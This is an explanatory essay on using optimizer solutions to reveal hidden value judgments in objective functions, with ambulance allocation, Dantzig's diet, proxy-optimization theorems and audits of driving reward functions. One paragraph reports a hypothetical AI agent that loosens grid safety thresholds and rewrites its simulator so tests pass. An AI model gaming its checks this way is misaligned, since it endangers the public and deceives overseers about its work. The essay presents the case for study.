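# Using optimizer outputs to reveal hidden value judgments in objective functions

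## What an objective function decides and why its solutions show it

Mathematical optimization is the search for the best solution among many, by a stated measure of what counts as best. Transport planners use it to draw up routes, investors use it to divide money among assets, and engineers use it to train machine-learning models. The measure is the objective function: a formula that gives each possible solution a single score, which the user then tries to maximize or minimize. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, write the general problem like this:

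minimize f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ, for i = 1, …, m

Here x is the list of quantities the decision-maker can set, and f₀ is the objective function, which gives each solution a score. Each line fᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ is a constraint, and a solution is permitted if it satisfies all of them. An optimum is a permitted solution with the best score. Maximizing a score is the same as minimizing its negative, so one form covers both cases.

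Many objective functions in planning are weighted sums. Each attribute, meaning one measured aspect of a solution such as cost, lives saved or waiting time, is multiplied by a number called its weight. The weights put unlike things on a common scale, and somebody has to choose them. An attribute left out of the formula has a weight of zero, whether or not anyone intended that. A hidden value judgment is a ranking or trade-off that an objective function implies but that the people who wrote it did not knowingly choose. Such a judgment can be easy to see in the solution the formula ranks best, even when it is hard to see in the formula itself.

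### An ambulance service with ten crews

Suppose an ambulance service has to divide its crews between a city and the surrounding countryside, with x city crews and y rural crews. It has staff for 10 crews, so x + y ≤ 10. A city crew costs 1 unit of budget, and a rural crew costs 2 because it covers longer distances. The budget is 16 units, so x + 2y ≤ 16. A city crew saves 3 lives a year and a rural crew saves 2. The service decides to maximize lives saved, 3x + 2y.

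The formula's optimum is ten city crews and no rural ones, written (10, 0), which saves 30 lives a year. Staffing limits the service to ten crews, and each crew moved from the countryside to the city saves one more life a year. The countryside has no ambulance even though six of the 16 budget units are unspent. Nobody at the service decided that this was acceptable. It follows from a formula that few people would object to, but that has no term for rural cover.

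The example is invented and simplified. In a real city, the tenth crew would save fewer lives than the first, so the result would be less extreme. But planners do face this conflict. *Improving ambulance coverage in a mixed urban-rural region in Norway* (van den Berg, Fiskerstrand and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a trade-off between backup cover in busy urban areas and having even one ambulance within reach in quiet rural ones.

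### Four places where a value judgment can hide

The simplest way for an objective function to hide a value judgment is to omit an attribute, like rural cover in the example. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, imagine a shirt company that minimizes the cost of its textiles and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The model's designer may have overlooked those conditions or knowingly left them out. The formula is the same either way, so inspecting it can show that working conditions have no weight but not whether anyone intended that. Omissions can also be partial. A common model for siting ambulance bases counts how many people live within a set distance or travel time of a base. *Locating helicopter ambulance bases in Iceland* points out that this model ignores distance beyond the limit, so a farm just outside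 it counts the same as a farm three hours away.

Attributes that do appear in the formula raise a different problem, because any two weights set how much of one attribute is worth one unit of the other. Suppose the ambulance service subtracts 0.01 from the score for every hour that patients wait. The score now treats 100 hours of waiting as equal to one life. That rate may be sensible, but someone can choose 0.01 because it looks small, without working out the rate it implies.

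Modellers can also make value judgments when they choose what to include in the problem. The time horizon determines which years count; the British score for allocating donor livers, for instance, uses a five-year horizon. Modellers choose whose interests to count. Laufer and colleagues mention people living downstream of a factory, who may be harmed by its pollution without knowing that a decision took place. They also warn against treating connected decisions as separate. A transit authority that fixes the number of car-pool lanes before setting the road toll, for example, may get a poor answer to both.

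The last place a value judgment can be hidden is the rule for combining benefits across people. Maximizing the total number of lives saved ignores how those lives are distributed, though it sounds neutral because it gives every life the same value. Two other rules take distribution into account. One, the Bernoulli-Nash social welfare function, multiplies the parties' benefits together, and the other counts only the benefit to whichever party does worse. If the city and the countryside count as two parties, the three rules give different answers from the same ambulance data.

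| Rule for adding up | What the service maximizes | Best division (x, y) | City lives | Rural lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3x + 2y | (10, 0) | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Product | 3x × 2y | (5, 5) | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Worse-off party | the smaller of 3x and 2y | (4, 6) | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The two rules that give the countryside a service save five or six fewer lives a year than maximizing total lives saved. Researchers call such a loss the price of fairness. Reasonable people disagree about whether it is worth accepting, and a service that chooses "maximize lives saved" as its objective has decided that it is not.

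*Introducing fairness in Norwegian air ambulance base location planning* compares several ways of adding up benefits when choosing helicopter bases. Maximizing the plain sum concentrates coverage in the larger cities and leaves parts of the country largely uncovered. An iso-elastic function avoids leaving whole areas without cover. It adds up terms of the form u^(1−a)/(1−a), where u is the benefit to one party and a expresses aversion to inequality. When a is zero, the function is the plain sum. When a is one, each term becomes a logarithm, and the function ranks solutions by the product of the benefits. As a grows, it approaches ranking solutions only by the benefit to the worst-off party.

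Reading the formula may even suggest the wrong direction. *Ahead of the ambulance*, a 2026 study of where to train emergency volunteers, maximizes expected relief to patients. That objective rewards training people in rural areas, where volunteers are more likely to arrive before the ambulance. But in the solution, most of the trained volunteers were in urban areas, and the gap between city and countryside grew. Solving a case was necessary to show that the rural incentive was too small to change the decisions.

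Better data could settle these choices only in part. All three divisions in the table are Pareto optimal, meaning that no permitted change would help one party without hurting the other. Data can rule out wasteful plans, such as five city crews and two rural ones, but can't determine which efficient plan is best. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, observe that choosing among Pareto optima is itself the question of fairness. They conclude that a single score should never be the only guide where people are concerned. A planner can accept the observation and still use a score, provided someone has examined which efficient solution it leads to.

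Laufer and colleagues follow a project from measurement to use, so their list of neglected problems is broader. The six problems are misspecified values, badly drawn decision boundaries, neglect of other people's goals, mismeasurement, careless approximation, and the use of the word "optimal" as a justification. Mismeasurement matters here because the formula can look correct. They cite a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' future costs instead of their needs and, because of unequal access to care in the past, recommended too few Black patients for extra help. They also note that swapping "maximize" and "minimize" turns the worst plan into an optimal one. Calling a plan optimal describes how it relates to a formula and gives no reason to adopt it.

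Solutions also show that expressing a value as a constraint still involves a judgment, because they tend to land exactly on the constraint's limit. If the ambulance service requires at least two rural crews, the optimum becomes (8, 2), and the formula gives no reason to prefer a third. Whoever sets the minimum at two is therefore deciding how much coverage rural areas are owed.

### Dantzig's diet

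A well-known case of an objective function going visibly wrong involves a diet. In 1947 the American mathematician George Dantzig devised the simplex algorithm for linear programming, the branch of optimization in which the objective function and the constraints are all weighted sums. To test it on a realistic problem, he used one that the economist George Stigler had published in 1945, which was to find the cheapest combination of foods, from a list of 77, that meets nine nutritional requirements. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 man-days to find the optimum, which cost $39.69 a year. Stigler's answer, found largely by trial, cost 24 cents more.

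Stigler made a value judgment when he gave taste zero weight in his formula, but he made it openly. He wrote that professional dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much as his because dieticians consider taste, variety and the prestige of foods, which his formula left out. He added that nobody recommended his diets for anyone.

Dantzig had less luck when he applied the method to his own diet. He told the story in *The Diet Problem* (1990), which the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. In the early 1950s, he was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, when his doctor told him to lose weight. He set a limit of 1,500 calories a day. He reasoned that the trouble with diets is hunger, so he decided to maximize the feeling of being full, which he measured as the weight of a food minus the weight of its water. He entered data on more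 than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701 computer and told his wife, Anne, to serve whatever diet it produced.

The first menu was a bit weird but conceivable, except for 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water content, so all of it counted as filling. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and ran the program again. The new menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water at breakfast and had to spit out the brine. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor said most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, which he remembered as the beginning of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

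The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, so he capped the bran as well. The following menu was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of the bran. Anne then got tired of this, took the good ideas from the menus and put him on her own diet, on which he lost 22 pounds.

These failures have different causes. The vinegar was a data error and reveals nothing about Dantzig's priorities, since with the right water content the same formula would have given vinegar almost no credit. The bouillon cubes came from a missing constraint. The model didn't account for the harm salt does, because the people who wrote the requirements took it for granted. The molasses appeared because Dantzig had capped one dense food but kept dry weight as a crude measure of fullness, so the program moved to the next dense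 food. His cap on bouillon had the same weakness, because it limited cubes rather than salt, and any other salty food could have replaced them. Analysts therefore need to find the cause of a surprising solution before treating it as evidence about values.

Dantzig did not foresee any of this, although by his own account he had given much thought to the objective. Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* offers an explanation that fits. People who test a formula in their heads tend to think of normal options they already find good, then check that the formula ranks those highly. Nobody considers 200 bouillon cubes as a dinner, so nobody checks how they would score, but a solver compares every permitted option. *Unforeseen maximum* also describes the molasses pattern in general terms. After a designer excludes one bad option, the next-highest-scoring one is often similar.

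### Why omitted attributes go to extremes

Russell (2014) observed in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimization will often set the rest to extreme values. This happens because the variables compete for resources. In the ambulance example, once all ten crews are at work, the number of lives saved is 30 − y, so each rural crew lowers the score by one. The objective gives no offsetting credit for rural cover, so optimization reduces y to zero.

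*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this into a theorem. In its model, a person's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise at once, and each has a lowest possible value. The person gives a machine a proxy, an objective function that contains only J of the L attributes (J < L). The machine then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as possible.

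Their first result is that if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. To prove this, suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy does contain. The proxy would rise, so the process could not have settled.

That alone does not make the outcome bad, but the main theorem gives two conditions under which it is. First, the states that satisfy the resource limit and reach any given level of utility must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. For any chosen level of utility, if that attribute's minimum is sufficiently low, optimizing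 any fixed proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than that level, whichever attributes they chose to include.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best possible total is 20, with five units of each. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, the optimum has about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation the total rises for a while before it falls, so a designer who looks only at early results sees improvement.

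The effect has limits that matter to anyone looking for omissions by examining optima. It disappears if the machine must hold the missing attributes constant, because every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. A person who can stop the machine or replace the proxy as circumstances change can also avoid it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates produce steady improvement if the proxy always contains the attributes that matter most at that moment, the machine wastes nothing, and the world changes slowly compared with the person's corrections. The philosopher Sven Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions are demanding, since someone who could measure every attribute and its importance would hardly need a proxy.

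Neth also argues that the compactness condition is too weak to guarantee harm, because an attribute may reach its floor before the loss outweighs the gain. In one of his examples, a person starts with two units each of happiness and beauty, a total of 4. Maximizing happiness alone drives beauty to zero but raises the total to about 4.25. He considers the condition too strong as well, because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can also fail under those functions. He proposes a simpler test, Actual Balance, which is met when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. If the test is met, fully optimizing the proxy leads to a worse state than the present one.

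This test suits the ambulance service better than the original theorem does. Suppose the service now runs four city crews and six rural ones. If its managers believe that any plan without rural crews is worse than the present arrangement, maximizing lives saved will make the service worse by their own standards. If they believe that saving 30 lives with no rural cover is better than saving 24 with it, (10, 0) is the right answer. The calculation shows which plan the formula selects, and the managers have to judge whether they want that plan.

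An objective function can also omit something without its solution showing it. If a rural crew in the example saved 4 lives a year instead of 2, maximizing 3x + 4y would give (4, 6), with 36 lives saved and a well-covered countryside. Rural cover would still have no weight in the formula. The solution would include it only because it now rises with lives saved, and it would vanish again if the figure went back to 2. An optimum exposes a missing attribute only where that attribute competes with the ones in the score, so a single reassuring solution is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

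Designers also can't count on patching each failure as it turns up. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who has seen either trick can forbid it, but excluding all such tricks in advance is far harder. Marklund and colleagues prove that the information a designer must supply grows with the effort of identifying one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes needed as fallbacks when some prove unattainable. Their main proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which is a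 strong assumption because people routinely generalize between outcomes. They extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes, but their argument that the designer would still need to supply an enormous amount of information rests on further simplifying assumptions.

They also prove that a restrained optimizer can do some good with an imperfect objective that would lead an unrestrained one to disaster. But when the aim is to inspect the objective, this argues for optimizing without restraint, at least on paper. A planner who starts from five crews on each side and stops the search early, at (7, 3), will see 27 lives saved, two more than before, and may find nothing wrong with the formula. If the search continues to (10, 0), the planner will find it hard to overlook that the rural side has no cover.

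## Calculating the exchange rates an objective implies

Arithmetic on the formula can reveal some value judgments before anyone runs an optimizer. The simplest calculation gives the implied exchange rate, which is the amount of one attribute that makes up for losing one unit of another. In a weighted sum w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, losing one unit of the first attribute lowers the score by w₁, and gaining w₁/w₂ units of the second restores it, so the exchange rate is the ratio of the weights. By this calculation, the ambulance service's weight of 0.01 per hour of waiting implied 100 hours per life. The exchange rate depends on the units as well as the weights. If the service recorded waiting in minutes and kept the same 0.01, a life would be worth 100 minutes.

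An objective can imply an exchange rate far from any its designers would defend. CARLA is a driving simulator used to train reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximize a reward function, the objective function that scores their behavior. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports that CARLA's original reward function gave 1 point per meter of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore reduced the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimeters of progress. A crash also ended the drive, so the car lost any points it would have earned on the rest of the route. Ending the drive was a much bigger deterrent than the penalty, but the ratio of the weights does not include it.

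An analyst can also compare an implied rate with one that somebody chose openly. Suppose the ambulance service subtracts 0.5 from its score for every $1 million it spends, which values a life at $2 million. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $11.6 million in 2020. The service's managers should be able to explain the gap, although it doesn't prove the service wrong.

### Rates that change from place to place

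When the objective function is not a weighted sum, the exchange rate depends on the starting point. For a smooth function U(a, b), the rate at any point is the ratio of the partial derivatives, (∂U/∂a)/(∂U/∂b). Each partial derivative measures how fast the score changes when one attribute changes and the other stays fixed. For example, the rule that multiplies city and rural benefits together scores x city crews and y rural crews as 3x × 2y. The derivatives are 6y and 6x, so one city crew is worth y/x rural crews. That is one rural crew at (5, 5) but a quarter of one at (8, 2), where rural crews are scarce.

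The Human Development Index, with which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ranks countries, has a similar form. Since 2010 it has been the geometric mean of three indices, for health, education and income. UNDP's *Technical notes* give the health index as (L − 20)/(85 − 20), where L is life expectancy in years. The income index uses the logarithm of income per person, Y, measured from a fixed floor, Y₀. Dividing one derivative by the other gives the value of an extra year of life expectancy, in dollars of annual income per person:

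Y × ln(Y/Y₀) ÷ (L − 20)

Income appears twice in this expression, so the value of a year of life rises faster than income does. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that the 2010 index valued a year at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, where income was barely above the floor, and at about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the highest income was only 460 times the lowest. A policy that raised annual income in Zimbabwe by 52 cents a person and shortened lives by a year would have increased the country's score.

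UNDP adopted the geometric mean because the earlier index, a plain average, treated its three components as perfect substitutes. But the change lowered the value placed on longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. Ravallion noted that the Human Development Reports had never explicitly discussed the index's trade-offs, and suggested that its designers may not have adequately considered which trade-offs were acceptable.

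By Ravallion's account, Francisco Rodriguez, who defended the Human Development Index, considered its trade-offs irrelevant and even thought it incorrect to calculate them. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodriguez also faulted the old index for assuming constant trade-offs, which is a complaint about exchange rates. Ravallion's argument is stronger, since any single score that combines income and longevity trades one for the other, whatever its designers intend. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* examines the type of index that Ravallion proposed instead, and finds that its trade-offs are more sensible than those of the Human Development Index but its rankings are less so. An analyst therefore has to check an index's rankings as well as its exchange rates.

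### Testing whether the function ranks outcomes as people do

A preference-order test starts with two outcomes, A and B, that nearly everyone would rank the same way. If people consider A worse than B, then A's total score, G(A), should be lower than G(B). The test suits people who can rank two outcomes but would struggle to score them.

Suppose one ambulance plan saves 28 lives a year with 1,000 total hours of patient waiting, and another saves 20 lives with 100 hours. If the objective subtracts 0.01 from lives saved for each hour of waiting, the first plan scores 28 − 10 = 18 and the second scores 20 − 1 = 19. The second plan therefore ranks higher, even though eight more people die, because it saves 900 hours of waiting, or about five minutes per call for a service with 10,000 calls a year. Most people would reject that ranking, so the weight on waiting is too high.

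One such mismatch shows that the function is flawed, but not how seriously, unless people strongly prefer the outcome that the function ranks lower. Passing the test on one pair means little, so it is worth testing many. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the results into a score. If a person and a function agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, with no ties, the score is (P − Q)/(P + Q), which ranges from −1 to 1.

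In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this score with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners who were tuning the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six saw the score after each change and five did not. Agents trained on the first group's functions reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the second group, though results varied widely within these tiny groups. Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times.

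### Finding how much risk the function accepts

A function can rank outcomes correctly when each is certain and still reward too much risk. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 paper, a successful drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. That order is right, but a drive with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked.

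To find where the function draws the line, take three outcomes: a bad one (A), a good one (C), and one in between (B) that is available for certain. The indifference point is the probability p at which the function rates B equally with a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise:

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

Solving for p gives p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A)).

Suppose a successful drive scores +10, idling 0 and a crash −20. Driving and idling then have equal expected scores when the probability of success is p = 20/30 = 2/3, and driving scores higher whenever more than two in three drives succeed. At p = 2/3, the car completes two trips for every crash. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, the car travels 2.5 trip lengths per crash, or 25 km if each trip is 10 km.

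The same calculation works in reverse. Suppose people would tolerate one crash per 500,000 km. On 10 km trips, that is 50,000 trip lengths, or 49,999.5 successful trips per crash. When idling scores 0, the number of successes per crash at the indifference point equals the loss from a crash divided by the gain from a success, so the crash must score −499,995, or about −500,000. This is 25,000 times the original penalty. If the car also earns points for progress before it crashes, the penalty must be even larger.

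Indifference points are also useful outside driving. Suppose the ambulance service saves 25 lives a year with its present dispatch system. A new system would save 30 if it worked and 10 if it failed. The indifference point is a success probability of p = (25 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 0.75, so a service that maximizes expected lives saved should switch if the chance of failure is below one in four. Managers who would want better odds before risking 15 lives to save five more disagree with the value judgment in that objective.

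### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

In a 2021 study, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, Knox and colleagues applied these tests to other researchers' reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied 10 in depth. Only one of the 10 described its task completely, so they got the missing details from the other papers' authors. One task made collisions impossible, which left nine reward functions to test. For each, they estimated the total score for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, a car that stays parked, and a drive that reaches its destination.

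Seven of the nine functions ranked the crash above staying parked. The table gives the estimates for two of those seven and for the two that passed.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Km per crash at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None: crash ranks above parking |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | None: crash ranks above parking |
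| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Crowded streets | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 |

The paper reports a crash score of −515.71 for the crowded streets, but this omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The formula gives −2,342, which matches the paper's own indifference point.

The roundabout function shows how ordinary-looking weights go wrong. It deducts 10 points for a collision and 1 point for each second the car stands still. If an obstacle permanently blocks the car and more than 10 seconds remain, driving into it scores better than waiting.

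Knox and colleagues compared the indifference points with the crash rates of American drivers. They multiplied the rate of police-reported crashes among 16–17-year-olds by 37 to estimate the rate for drivers of that age who are legally drunk. All nine functions had indifference points at higher crash rates than this estimate. The lowest, from the function for crowded streets, was 2,000 times the estimated rate for drunk teenagers.

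These figures depend on assumptions about speed and trip length, and one of the nine functions came from a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply. All nine rank arriving above crashing, so training on them still discourages crashes that a car can avoid without giving up much else. The tests show only that the functions favor driving even when it is far too dangerous to set out. More careful assumptions would be unlikely to change that, since even the strictest function has a 2,000-fold gap.

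Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found similar habits in a later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. They report that most of the functions they examined add their terms together, and that designers set collision penalties by hand, often without regard to how severe the collision is. The only validation method they found was the set of checks from the 2021 study, which they consider hard to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

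Newer functions give mixed results. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) awards 1 point for reaching the goal and deducts 0.75 for a collision. A drive that ends in a collision scores below staying parked, as it should, but the simulation lets cars continue after a collision, so one that crashes once and then arrives scores 0.25, more than staying parked. *SceneFactory* (2026) uses +45 for the goal and −6 for a collision. If its smaller terms are ignored, the break-even success rate is p = 6/51, so a car that crashed on seven trips out of eight and reached the goal on the other would still outscore one that never moved. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) is stricter. It scores driving in segments of 3.2 seconds, and a collision replaces everything the car earned in that segment with −5, so progress within the segment cannot offset a crash.

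A lenient rate can also be deliberate. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) draws each simulated car's collision penalty at random to create a varied population of drivers. All of these functions come from simulation research, so they are poor evidence about the objectives companies use in cars on public roads.

### Whether large penalties stop a car from learning

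Researchers may have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if every crash deducts 500,000 points, it may correctly learn that it drives too badly for moving to be worthwhile. It then never gets the practice it needs. *DriveMind* (2025) reports near-zero speeds in a system whose only reward was a penalty for collisions. Because that function gave nothing for progress, staying still was the best solution rather than a failure to learn. Another system in the same comparison is more relevant, since it had a reward for smooth driving and still drove too cautiously because large safety penalties dominated.

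Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its full value as the driving improves. Both methods keep the correct penalty in the function that defines the task and use leniency only as a temporary training aid. This answers the objection in principle, because how well an agent drives today does not affect how bad a crash is. But in their 2021 study, Knox and colleagues did not test either method on a function that passes their checks, and they listed this as future work.

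*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses over-caution differently, by combining a collision penalty meant to dominate every other term with a penalty for unnecessary stops. This combination needs its own exchange-rate check, because the penalties for enough unnecessary stops could add up to the penalty for a crash.

Training can also shrink a large penalty. Some algorithms clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, illustrate this problem with rewards of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the goal. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 would turn the collision penalty into −1. If idling earns 0, the indifference point would fall from about a million trip lengths per crash to 1.5. The analyst should therefore test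 the rewards the algorithm receives as well as those in the written formula.

### Missing, duplicated and prescriptive terms

The 2021 study has eight checks. One, for loopholes, requires examining a trained agent's behavior, and another is a warning against tuning a function by trial and error. Three others require only a list of the function's terms.

To find missing attributes, the analyst lists everything that matters about an outcome and checks whether each item is in the formula. A missing item may be a sign of a mistake, but it doesn't prove one. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. Abouelazm and colleagues found nine papers that left out comfort, and report that the functions they reviewed consistently overlooked fuel efficiency and cost.

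Duplicated attributes distort exchange rates in a less obvious way. If one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair costs, damage to the car counts twice, and its true exchange rate depends on both weights. The ambulance formula has the same problem. Some patients die because of long waits, so an hour of delay lowers the score through both the waiting term and the lives saved term, by more than 0.01 in total. The designer can fix this by splitting the overlapping terms into separate harms and counting each once.

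The last of these checks is for terms that reward behavior instead of results. Knox's slides state the rule as "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." At least 13 of the 19 papers broke it. Their functions rewarded cars for staying near the center of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes, all of which usually go with good driving. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the designers noted that their cars took slower lines because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

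Designers add such terms because an agent that earns points only on arrival may take a very long time to learn anything. Potential-based shaping can give hints without changing which behavior is best, under certain conditions. Muslimani and colleagues give the formula as r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where r is the original reward, Φ assigns a number to each situation, s and s′ are the situations before and after an action, and γ is the discount on future rewards. With no discount (γ = 1), the added terms cancel over a whole drive, except for the first and last situations, so a car that circles back to where it started gains nothing from the hints. None of the eight papers with prescriptive terms that Knox and colleagues studied in depth separated its hints from its true objective or offered any guarantee that the hints leave the best behavior unchanged.

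A designer can often replace a prescriptive term by asking what it is for. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) recommends asking why each objective matters until the answers are ends in themselves. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimize time." If the ambulance service added a bonus for every crew stationed in the countryside, the same question would lead it to score how quickly rural patients get help instead, and a crew parked where nobody lives would earn nothing.

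## Generating solutions to inspect and diagnosing the surprises

Comparing pairs of outcomes tests only the outcomes that somebody has thought of. An optimizer can produce others, and an analyst looking for hidden value judgments should examine more than the best solution. The worst one can be just as informative. Among ambulance plans that use all ten crews, the plan with four city crews and six rural ones ranks last under the formula that maximizes lives saved, but first under the rule that counts only the worse-off party. Managers who consider this plan the fairest would learn a lot from finding it last in the lives-saved ranking.

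The analyst can also push one attribute at a time to its limit. The budget allows at most eight rural crews. Hiring all eight would leave no money for city crews, and the service would save 16 lives. Nobody would want this plan, but managers who see it will know not to fix the lack of rural cover by simply maximizing rural crews. When there are few enough options, the analyst can score every one instead of searching. Researchers have done this with some reward models, which are neural networks that score the outputs of other AI models.

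### Why a single optimum can mislead

Several solutions may tie for the best score, and the solver then returns one arbitrarily. Suppose a rural crew saved three lives a year, the same as a city crew. Every plan with ten crews and no more than six of them rural would save 30 lives a year. The solver might return ten city crews, or four city crews and six rural ones, and neither answer would show that the formula favors the city or the countryside.

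A tiny change in the data can also hide a good alternative. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a triangle of permitted solutions whose corners are (1, 100), (100, 1) and (100, 100). The objective is to maximize the first number, and the second measures a concern the model leaves out. Every point on the edge between (100, 1) and (100, 100) is optimal, so the omitted concern can score anywhere from 1 to 100. If the last corner moves slightly, to (99, 100), the only optimum is (100, 1), which gives the omitted concern its lowest possible score. Choosing (99, 100) instead would raise that score a hundredfold while reducing the main objective by 1%.

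For this reason, analysts also examine near-optimal solutions, whose scores lie within a stated margin of the best. If the lowest possible cost is f* and the margin is ε, these are the permitted solutions with f(x) ≤ (1 + ε)f*. In the ambulance example, a 10% margin includes the five plans that save at least 27 lives: (10, 0), (9, 0), (9, 1), (8, 2) and (7, 3).

### The hop-skip-jump method

Most real problems have far too many near-optimal solutions to list, and many of them are nearly identical. The hop-skip-jump method picks out a few that differ sharply. E. Downey Brill, a civil engineer at the University of Illinois, developed it in the late 1970s, and Brill, Chang and Hopkins presented it in 1982 in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*. An earlier report by the same three researchers, Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources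 Planning Problems*, sets out the steps:

1. Solve the original problem and record the best score.
2. Decide how much worse a solution may be, and add a constraint that holds every later solution to that limit.
3. Drop the original objective. Instead, minimize the sum of all the quantities that were above zero in the first solution, so that the next solution relies on them as little as possible.
4. Add to that sum any other quantities that are above zero in the new solution, and minimize again.
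5. Repeat step 4 until no new solutions appear or there are enough different ones.

The ambulance service's first solution is (10, 0), where only x, the number of city crews, is above zero. Step 3 therefore minimizes x while still saving at least 27 lives a year. Each crew moved to the countryside means one fewer life saved, so the answer is (7, 3). The managers can now discuss whether having three rural crews is worth saving three fewer lives a year.

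The next round is less useful. Both quantities are now above zero, so the method minimizes x + y and finds (9, 0), which is the original plan with one fewer crew. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (Crozier, 2025) describes a variant that gives more weight to quantities that have appeared more often. This variant would minimize 2x + y, find (7, 3) again and stop. The method soon runs out of new plans because it has only two quantities to vary.

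Brill, Chang and Hopkins tested the method on a land-use problem from a regional planning commission. It produced plans that met the targets for the modeled objectives but had drastically different patterns of land use.

Choosing the margin in step 2 is a value judgment. A 20% margin would let the ambulance service reach (4, 6), but with six extra deaths a year. Energy planners sometimes allow costs 30% above the minimum, but a 30% margin here would mean accepting up to nine extra deaths a year. Trying several margins and reporting what each one allows is therefore safer than picking a single figure by convention.

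### Serving concerns that the model leaves out

Planners already had methods for finding Pareto optimal plans across several objectives, but these methods can only weigh objectives that somebody has written down. Brill argued in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* that when a model omits something important, the best plan may be inferior under the model's objectives, so someone who looks only at the model's Pareto optima would never see it.

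In *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems*, Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues (2021) drew 500,000 samples from the near-optimal region of a cost-minimizing model of the European electricity system. Some of the sampled plans cost slightly more than the optimum but did better on economic equality, land use and speed of construction.

The same kind of search can show what all the good plans have in common. Dubois and Ernst (2021), in *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems*, minimize one quantity, such as new transmission lines, while keeping the total cost within a margin. The result is the least of that quantity that any near-optimal plan needs. For the ambulance service, a 10% margin means saving at least 27 lives. Every plan that does so needs at least seven city crews, but the formula doesn't require any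 rural crews.

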